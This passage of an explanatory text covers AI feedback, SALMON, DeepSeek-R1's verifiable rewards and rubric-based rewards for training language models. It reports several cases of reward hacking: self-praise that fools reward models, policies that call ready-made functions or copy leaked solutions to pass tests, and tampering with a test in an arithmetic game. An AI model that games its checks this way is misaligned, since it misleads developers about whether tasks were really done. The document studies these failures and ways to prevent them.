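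Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, based on GPT-4's price at the time, and a human label $0.67, based on Google's standard rate for annotating about 300 words. Comparing expert work costs far more, at $86 per comparison in GDPval, and a model would also have to read much more text to judge it.

PaLM 2 Large matched the human label on 78% of pairs of summaries, while annotators agree with each other on 73–77%. The 78% figure covers only pairs on which the annotator had been very confident, so the model was not necessarily more reliable than a person. The model matched at most 69% of the helpfulness labels and 72% of the harmlessness labels.

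The order of the summaries also affected the models' choices. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position on 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so on 56%. The researchers therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

They also tried a version without a reward model, in which a language model scored every new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. In 60% of comparisons, evaluators preferred its summaries to those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the same language model's labels. Direct scoring has no reward model that can go out of date, but a language model's judgments can also become less reliable on unfamiliar responses. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists this among the risks of RLAIF, along with bias and overconfidence.

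*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as the reverse. Suppose each annotator is right 75% of the time and makes independent mistakes, while a model is right 85% of the time but always makes the same mistakes. One AI label is then more likely to be right than one human label, but a majority vote of five annotators is right 90% of the time, while asking the model five times leaves it at 85%. At Lee and colleagues' prices, the five human labels cost $3.35, or 56 times as much as one AI label.

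Training makes a consistent mistake more serious because the policy can learn to exploit it. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law. These fields include many of the intricate tasks for which human labels are hardest to get.

### How SALMON makes labels from principles

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness. In *SALMON*, Sun and colleagues tried to do without new human labels altogether. They started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, before any of Meta's fine-tuning, and called the result Dromedary-2. The base model wrote its own demonstrations, guided by 17 rules and six worked examples in its prompt. The labelling then had five steps:

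1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. The same model compares them under each of ten principles, such as conciseness and honesty. The score for a principle is the logarithm of the probability that the model picks A, minus the logarithm of the probability that it picks B. The model makes each comparison in both orders, and the researchers average the two scores.
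3. A program draws a few of the principles at random and replaces some of them with their opposites.
4. The principle with the largest gap decides which response counts as better.
5. A reward model reads the prompt, a response and the selected principles, and learns to score the better response higher.

Suppose memo A is short, while memo B is long and covers more risks. The invented scores below are positive when the model rates A above B.

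| Principle | A shown first | B shown first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Accurate | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Comprehensive | −1.6 | −2.4 | −2.0 |

Whichever memo comes first gains 0.4, and averaging removes this advantage. Without the swap, A would have looked slightly more accurate when it came first.

Comprehensiveness has the largest gap, so memo B wins under these three principles. If the program replaces comprehensiveness with its opposite, a preference for leaving things out, the score of −2.0 becomes 2.0 and memo A wins. Training therefore gives the reward model the same two memos with opposite labels, and the model can predict both only by using the principles.

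Letting the largest gap decide is a weakness on intricate tasks because it favours whichever difference is clearest to the labelling model, and length is much easier to judge than legal accuracy. If memo A relies on a precedent that the model doesn't recognise as overruled, the gap for accuracy will be close to zero, so accuracy will rarely decide the label, however much it matters to the client.

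During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model three principles for each prompt, drawn from a second list of 14. They made the principle on consistent reasoning more likely to be drawn for reasoning problems, and the ethical one more likely for prompts designed to provoke harm.

### Adding a rule instead of collecting labels

In early experiments, Sun and colleagues noticed three kinds of reward hacking. The policy gave general advice instead of solving the user's problem, praised its own answer at the end, and taught more than the user had asked, for example by adding a similar problem after solving a math problem.

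Sun and colleagues wrote a rule against each habit and added it to the principles given to the reward model, which changed the model's scores without collecting labels on such responses or retraining it. One rule was that the policy should avoid commenting on its own response. According to the paper, training on opposite principles had taught the reward model to handle prohibitions.

To test the rule against self-praise, the researchers took pairs of responses that people had already labelled and added sentences calling a response helpful, accurate and detailed. The results only make sense if they added this praise to the worse response. The table shows how often each reward model still scored the better response higher.

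| Reward model | Original pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on existing preference data only | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| SALMON, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| SALMON, rule against self-praise | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The rule had a large effect, but it also specified what to penalise in the altered pairs. A reward model that penalised self-praise and ignored everything else would do very well on those pairs, which is probably why 89.8% is so much higher than the result on the original pairs.

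The test also suggests that SALMON's reward model may have inherited its weakness to self-praise from the model that supplied its labels. When the researchers asked that model directly which response was more helpful, it picked the better one in only 20.0% of the pairs with self-praise. The reward model trained only on existing preference data was much harder to fool than SALMON's with its helpfulness principles. People then had to notice the flaw in SALMON's reward model and write a rule against it.

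Self-praise is easy to notice, but the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment could not have written a rule against invented statistics that they believed. A developer can write a general rule against invented evidence in advance, but the reward model must still detect which evidence is invented.

### Whether SALMON replaces RLHF

Sun and colleagues claim a "definitive confirmation" that RLAIF can fully replace RLHF. Their main evidence comes from MT-Bench, a set of two-turn chat prompts. GPT-4 graded the responses out of 10, and Dromedary-2 scored 7.4 to Llama 2-Chat's 6.9. They report that Dromedary-2 was trained with 6 human demonstrations, 31 principles and no human preference labels, whereas Llama 2-Chat used more than 27,000 demonstrations and 1.4 million preference labels.

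"No human preference labels" means that the team collected none of its own. The team trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and another 160,000 from a Stanford dataset before training it on SALMON's labels. The total of 31 principles is slightly low because it counts only the 17 rules for writing demonstrations and the 14 for reinforcement learning, leaving out the three rules against reward hacking and the labelling principles that appear on neither list.

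Dromedary-2 achieved much of its result before SALMON's reward model was used. After supervised fine-tuning on its own demonstrations, it scored 6.91, about the same as Llama 2-Chat's 6.88. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 7.37. Some of that gain may have come from a length bonus unrelated to the principles, which on general questions added one point of reward for about every 205 extra tokens. Sun and colleagues added the bonus because users and well-trained models tend to prefer longer answers. GPT-4, the judge, may have had the same preference.

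On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judged, Llama 2-Chat beat an older OpenAI model 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Dromedary-2. Sun and colleagues left human evaluation to future work, so the study doesn't show which chatbot people would have preferred.

Tests with known answers provide stronger evidence for Dromedary-2. It solved 40.6% of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 35.0% for Llama 2-Chat, and scored 66.3% against 52.2% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its largest lead was on questions in many languages, where it scored 64.3 against 27.9, but most of that gap came from Llama 2-Chat losing ability, since the base model scored 63.5.

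Changing the principles had only small effects in a separate test. Training with a list of honesty principles raised accuracy on questions about honesty from 77% to 80%. The whole test has 221 questions in four categories, so the gain was about two questions.

Sun and colleagues report that Dromedary-2 still invented information and made reasoning errors, and suggest that the limits of its reward model may be the cause. A labelling model given a principle that favours accurate legal memos still needs the legal knowledge to recognise them.

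SALMON therefore removed the need to collect new human labels, but people still chose the principles, read the outputs and decided what counted as reward hacking. The largest developers had combined human labels with written principles. In their comparison, Sun and colleagues list both human labels and Constitutional AI for GPT-4 and for Anthropic's Claude.

### Following principles that are new to the reward model

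A new rule helps only if the reward model can follow rules that were not in its training data. Yu, Zeng and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *RewardAnything* (2025). They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and 50 for testing. Four leading models, including GPT-4.1, scored and ranked groups of responses under each principle. An algorithm then kept the longest ranking in which enough models, for example three of the four, agreed on the order of each pair.

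The resulting reward model has 8 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before it scores a group of responses. It ordered 81.9% of test pairs correctly under the unfamiliar principles. The general-purpose model it started from reached 71.3%, three conventional reward models ranged from 63.0% to 71.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%.

A written principle can also reduce the bias towards long answers. In the hardest pairs in RM-Bench, another benchmark, the correct response is short and the wrong one is longer and better formatted. The best conventional reward model in the comparison chose correctly 56.1% of the time. RewardAnything scored 84.4% with a principle that put accuracy before length and presentation. Its starting model scored 74.4% with the same principle. Much of the advantage therefore came from using a model that could follow written instructions.

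When Yu and colleagues trained the model to imitate correct judgments instead of rewarding it for good ones, its accuracy on the unfamiliar principles fell sharply to 62.3%, below that of the starting model. They compare this variant to SALMON, though the resemblance is loose because SALMON's reward model learned to score preference pairs and did not write judgments. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that SALMON's reward model would have followed principles very different from those in its training.

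The test has a weakness, since the same four models supplied the labels for both training and testing. Two people checked each test ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. This would remove obvious mistakes, but not mistakes that convinced both the models and the people. GPT-4.1's score is also high partly because it was tested against labels it helped produce.

Yu and colleagues then trained a chatbot with one long principle, 2,000 prompts and no preference labels. The principle was to refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. The chatbot wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests than before, and more of its necessary refusals were constructive. The principle listed its aims in order of priority, and other experiments in the paper suggest that this order is important. Without such an order, resolving conflicts between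 helpfulness and safety is left to the reward model.

### A statistical test for replacing annotators

A developer who wants to use AI labels needs to know whether they are good enough for the task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the others. The model wins against the annotator if the data show, with statistical significance, that

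p(model) > p(annotator) − ε

Here p(model) is the share of items on which the model agrees with the other annotators at least as well as the annotator does, and p(annotator) is the share on which the annotator agrees with them at least as well as the model does. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the model is than the annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for multiple comparisons.

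Suppose three lawyers compare 100 pairs of memos. When the test leaves out the first lawyer, the model agrees better with the other two on 20 pairs, the first lawyer agrees better with them on 23, and the model and first lawyer tie on 57. Counting ties for both, p(model) is 0.77 and p(annotator) is 0.80. The model falls short by 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.07. This shortfall is far enough below the allowance for the model to win if ε is 0.2, but not if ε is 0.1.

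A model can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than the people it replaces. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, but mistakes in their work may also do the most harm. A developer working on medical or legal tasks would therefore have good reason to choose a smaller allowance.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt. The exception was a set of expert comparisons of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench, the dataset most like the preference labels used in RLHF. The strongest models tested were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. The experts also labelled only about 82 comparisons each on average, which makes it harder for any model to pass.

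The test measures agreement with annotators, so it cannot reveal mistakes they share. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categories such as "A is better", a model that always predicts the majority's choice gets the best possible score. If most of Wen and colleagues' students approved a program with a hidden bug, a judge that also approved it would score better than one that found the bug.

### Errors that users notice and model judges miss

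Users sometimes mention information about a response that a model judge lacks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether judges would recognise the improvements that result from this feedback. In one set of 2,000 responses, a model had inserted errors, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. A model also wrote the users' complaints for this set. In the other set, 1,000 real users had complained about a response.

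Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each response once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the error and the other did not.

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge chose the fixed response |
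|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Inserted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Complaints helped both models fix more errors, but the judge often failed to choose the corrected response. It chose that response 34% of the time, and the other 66% may include ties as well as choices of the uncorrected response.

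The figures for real complaints are less certain. A model also judged which revisions had fixed the error, and its judgments on real complaints agreed only weakly with human checks (kappa of 0.24). For the inserted errors, kappa was 0.81, so the 54.6% result is stronger evidence of a blind spot.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that models are worse at judging errors they cannot fix. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between Qwen3-8B's revisions in cases where only one revision had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed a complaint about the error. This is a problem for methods such as SALMON, in which one model both writes and labels the responses. Its labels are less reliable on errors it cannot fix without help, and those are the errors it most needs training on.

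A better general principle would probably not solve this problem. Even with a principle that requires accuracy, the judge could still overlook the condition missing from the database command. When the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of the inserted error, it mostly agreed with human annotators on whether a revision had fixed the error. But someone had to supply that description first, and on real tasks the user may be the only person who can.

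## DeepSeek-R1 and the use of automatic checks

In a method such as SALMON, the labelling model can only penalise mistakes that it recognises. Some tasks don't need such a judge because a simple program can check the result. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, the program gives a reward of 1 to every response that ends in 204 and 0 to all others. With this verifiable reward, nobody has to demonstrate how to solve the problem, which avoids the problem of inconsistent demonstrations seen in Llama 2's training. The check also applies to any new response, however different from earlier ones, whereas a reward model needs fresh human labels as the policy changes.

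The best-known use of verifiable rewards was in training DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company described the work in a January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published it in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. An accompanying model, R1-Zero, learned to reason from automatic checks alone, while R1's training combined the checks with demonstrations and reward models. Later models have far surpassed R1, but many developers have adopted its method.

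### How R1-Zero learned from groups of answers

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and told the model only to write out its reasoning before its final answer. It scored each response with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward required a correct final answer or, for a programming problem, code that passed a set of test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two tags, but neither reward depended on how the model reasoned.

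The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If a group has four answers, all in the right format, and only one is correct, the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The format reward adds the same amount to all four, so it doesn't affect their advantages. The accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If one of the wrong answers also lacked the tags, the total rewards would be 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be 1.41, 0, 0 and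 −1.41. Training would then neither encourage nor discourage the two wrong answers in the right format.

PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, normally needs a second model, often about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computation.

A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If a share p of the group is correct and all the answers have the same format, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question, so a single correct one would have an advantage of 3.9, compared with 1 if half were correct. But if all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the question. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of such groups. According to the statistical review *Reinforcement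 Learning from Human Feedback*, the main difficulty moves from noisy preferences to exploration, because successes may be rare.

The starting model therefore has to be fairly capable. In early experiments, DeepSeek's models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on competition mathematics, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially.

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the policy already writes at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about whether such training improves a model's reasoning or only makes it more likely to produce answers it could already produce. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that it improves reasoning. The two effects are hard to separate over a long training run, because getting better at easier problems can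 help a model start solving harder ones.

### Gains without human-written reasoning

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are well above the average for human competitors. On the hardest problems in MATH, another mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

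R1-Zero's responses also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, although longer responses contain more words of every kind.

Guo and colleagues say they left out human-written reasoning because it is slow to collect and introduces human biases, and because a model that imitates it can't discover better approaches that people don't use. They add that written solutions often omit the steps where someone checks or reconsiders their work. A finished legal memo, for example, rarely records the arguments its author tried and dropped. R1-Zero's results show that demonstrations of reasoning were unnecessary for these problems, but not that they would have held the model back.

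R1-Zero still learned from human reasoning indirectly, because its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. The training data also included web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated R1-Zero's training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. Copying other reasoning models can't explain that gain, but the model had still learned mathematics from human writing.

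Automatic checks also made it affordable to judge a very large number of answers. R1-Zero was trained on about 5.3 million answers, with 512 in each of 10,400 steps. DeepSeek estimates that renting the computers cost $202,000, or about 4 cents per answer, which covers both generating the answer and training on it. That is less than Lee and colleagues estimated for a single preference label, whether from a model or a person. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of the base model and of collecting problems with known answers.

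### Where demonstrations and preferences returned

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general conversation, which its training had not covered. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix these problems:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results.
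2. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Supervised fine-tuning on about 600,000 correct responses to reasoning problems, which the model from the second stage had written, and 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks.
4. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general prompts.

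People mostly edited and checked reasoning that a model had written. The preference labels in the last stage came from DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, rather than from people. It compared 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, judging each pair four times. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the overall lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

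The table shows scores after each stage. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 compares chat responses.

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
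| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

After the first stage, R1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME and 30 points lower on CNMO. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Later stages made up the loss on AIME but not on CNMO, where the finished R1 still scored nine points lower than R1-Zero. The finished R1 was much better than R1-Zero at competitive programming, so readable reasoning did not hurt its performance on every task.

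The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. A version of GPT-4 judges that benchmark, so the gain could partly reflect a bias common to model judges. But people also liked R1, which tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking a week after its release.

DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. This resembles the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured, although worse programming doesn't prove that the chat responses had become less helpful.

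For the same reason, DeepSeek used no reward models for R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues say that extending this kind of training to tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, "remains an open challenge".

### Passing the tests without doing the task

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because it is hard to tell whether they are correct. Checking a final answer against a known one is much easier, but a model can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and that response would receive the same accuracy reward as one with sound reasoning.

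Automatic checks can pass wrong solutions and reject correct ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, names the first error as the method's only failure mode. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, a correct answer can fail because its format differs from the reference answer's. OpenAI points out that the tests attached to real code changes can be too strict, because they were written to validate one particular change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats both errors as threats to training and classes reward hacking as a special case of passing wrong solutions.

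Software tests can miss many problems even when nobody is trying to exploit them. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes. The changes were written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has resolved a real software issue. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. Some rejected changes were just badly written, but others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

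The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, so the rate may be lower today. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. But a policy trained only on such tests would get no extra reward for fixing them, because the changes already earn the full reward.

Models can learn to exploit gaps in the tests used to train them. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write specialised code for graphics processors but passed the tests by calling ready-made functions instead. In an early training run for *Maco-RL* (2026), the model found copies of the correct solution that the developers had left accessible. On one set of programming tasks, it used them in 12% of all attempts and 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. If every attempt that used the copies earned a reward, the model's apparent success rate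 was about 29%, but it solved only about 16% of the tasks without them. The developers then removed the copies they had identified.

Better tests would help, but they are hard to write. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used language models to write extra tests to close the gaps, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct solution. For its competition data, DeepSeek had a model generate candidate tests, discarded those that rejected programs known to be correct, then selected tests that caught programs known to be wrong. This filtering requires a supply of correct and incorrect solutions, which competition websites have but most workplaces don't.

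Another option is to have a model look for cheating. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a model inspects each solution that passes the tests, and those it identifies as successful hacks receive no reward. This may catch many obvious cases, but it brings back a judge that can make mistakes and that a policy could learn to fool.

Human demonstrations may help here too. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses an arithmetic game in which the model can tamper with its own test. A policy trained only on the test result quickly learned to tamper with it. The researchers then added a second reward from a model that learns to distinguish human demonstrations from the policy's responses. With both rewards, the policy solved nearly as many problems as one trained on a test that it could not tamper with, and it rarely cheated, probably because cheating, once common, makes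 the policy's responses easy to distinguish from the demonstrations. Neither imitation nor the second reward improved accuracy much without the test result. The game is very simple, so the result may not carry over to complex tasks, where good human demonstrations are harder to get.

### How far automatic checks have spread

Other developers quickly repeated DeepSeek's approach. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists open replications, all of which used an accuracy reward and some of which added a reward for format or length. Their starting models had as few as 1.5 billion parameters, though several had already been trained on R1's responses.

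Verifiable rewards now cover much more than competition problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists formal proofs, facts that a program can look up in a database, and games with a clear winner. DeepSeek's reason for excluding proofs no longer applies when the model writes them in a formal language, because software such as Lean can check them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds instruction following, where a program might check that a response has the requested number of words.

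Developers have also begun training models on office work. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments. They found rapid growth in tasks such as editing spreadsheets, filing reports and navigating the sales software Salesforce. A program can often check these tasks by inspecting the finished file or database. Interviewees also named reward hacking as a top concern. The FAQ, published by the research group Epoch AI, cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

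Progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on either mathematics or chat prompts and rewarded them using either an automatic check or a reward model. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics with a check. With a check, however, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off whichever prompts were used, and further gains required a reward model. The models were fairly small and wrote single replies without extended reasoning, so the experiment does not cover training as long as R1-Zero's, in which a reward model would have been easier to exploit.

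For the memo on ending a supply contract, a program could confirm that every cited precedent exists, that no court has overruled it and that the quotations are accurate. Those checks would catch some serious mistakes that tired lawyers miss. But a memo could pass them all and still give the client the wrong advice, so the developer would need another source of reward for the legal argument, such as an expert's checklist.

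## Rubrics as Rewards and the use of expert checklists

No program can check the legal argument in a memo, so a developer could go back to preference labels for that part of the task. But Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training can lead to a poor result even with an unlimited supply of correct, up-to-date labels, because a label records which response won but not by how much.

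### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose a model can write contract memos either quickly, by going straight to an answer, or carefully, by checking every clause. It can't detect in advance which contracts contain a trap, so it has to write every memo the same way. The table gives invented marks out of 10.

| Way of writing | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 (has a trap) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
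| Quick | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

A lawyer who compares the two memos on each contract prefers the quick one twice and the careful one once. RLHF would therefore favour the quick way, although the careful way has the higher total. If every careful memo deserved a 1 instead of a 9, the quick way would be the right choice, but the lawyer's three preferences would be the same. No training method can choose correctly in both cases, because the data are identical.

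Zhao and colleagues extend this to a model with n such strategies. For any pretrained model and any method that learns only from rankings, there is some set of true scores for which the best achievable result beats the trained model's by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √n. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training loses. The problem disappears if the model can recognise which contracts have traps, because it can then write each memo in the better way.

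Inconsistency among annotators could help, because under the Bradley-Terry formula the share who prefer a response shows how much higher it scores than the alternative. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify that real annotators follow this formula. They also prove that a limit remains if the chance of a response being preferred is proportional to its score. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related result for both RLHF and DPO, and argues for feedback that includes scores.

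To see whether this affects reasoning, Zhao and colleagues took 50 questions, mostly mathematics and logic, and generated two correct answers to each, one in which the model went back to reconsider a step. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as the annotator, chose the more direct answer in a large majority of cases. That choice is reasonable when both answers are right, but it discourages reconsidering steps, a habit that catches mistakes on other problems. R1-Zero developed this habit when its reward came from automatic checks. The experiment would be stronger with human annotators.

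A small number of scores can remove most of the loss, and the number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of n. Meta's "significantly better" ratings gave Llama 2's reward model a little information of this kind. A rubric goes further by giving every response a score.

### How a checklist becomes a reward

Rubrics come from educational assessment. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), AI researchers first used rubrics to evaluate models and later to train them. SALMON's principles apply to every prompt, whereas a rubric usually contains criteria for one prompt, such as a requirement that a memo discuss the notice period in clause 14.

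The best-known training method is that of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, used about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. Training has five steps:

1. A model reads a question and a reference answer, and writes a list of criteria. GPT-4o wrote the medical lists and o3-mini the scientific ones, with 7.5 criteria on average.
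2. The same model marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The researchers gave these categories weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, writes 16 responses to the question.
4. GPT-4o-mini decides whether each response meets each criterion.
5. GRPO, the algorithm used for DeepSeek-R1, trains the policy on the resulting rewards.

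The reward is the weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. With a single criterion, that the final answer matches a known one, this is the accuracy reward used for R1-Zero.

In the main experiments, the expert knowledge in the criteria came from reference answers written by experts or stronger models. No physician or scientist wrote the criteria.

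One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented responses. Response A recommends 150 mEq without showing the calculation, while Response B includes the calculation but recommends 400 mEq.

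| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full deficit | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

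Both responses earn 0.74, although B recommends more than twice the reference dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, because a response that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One alternative is to group criteria so that a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it.

A criterion's wording can also cause problems. The dataset words the last item as a mistake, "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", but the formula works only if pitfalls are worded as requirements. A grader that took the item literally would reward a response for leaving out the warning.

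Gunjal and colleagues also tried having GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and give the response one mark from 1 to 10, instead of using a fixed sum. The grader could then mark response B down heavily for its dose. This version did best overall, but a developer can no longer trace a low reward to a particular criterion.

### Where the gains came from

For medicine, Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025 that has 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. The main comparison was with a model trained using a grader that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics improved on it by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, did worse than rubrics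 written for each question.

In a separate experiment, the researchers compared model-written rubrics with the physicians' own by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Marks from 1 to 10, grader sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
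| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the grader a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points without any rubric, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer to compare with. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference-answer baseline, but the difference was only 0.3 points.

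Imitation of expert answers did worst. This suggests that a developer with few expert answers may gain more by using them to write rubrics than by using them as demonstrations. The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, although a difference of about one point may be noise.

In the main results, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench test. Some of the 31% gain may therefore come from learning what this grader accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable evidence because its questions have fixed answers.

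### Whether physicians agree about single criteria

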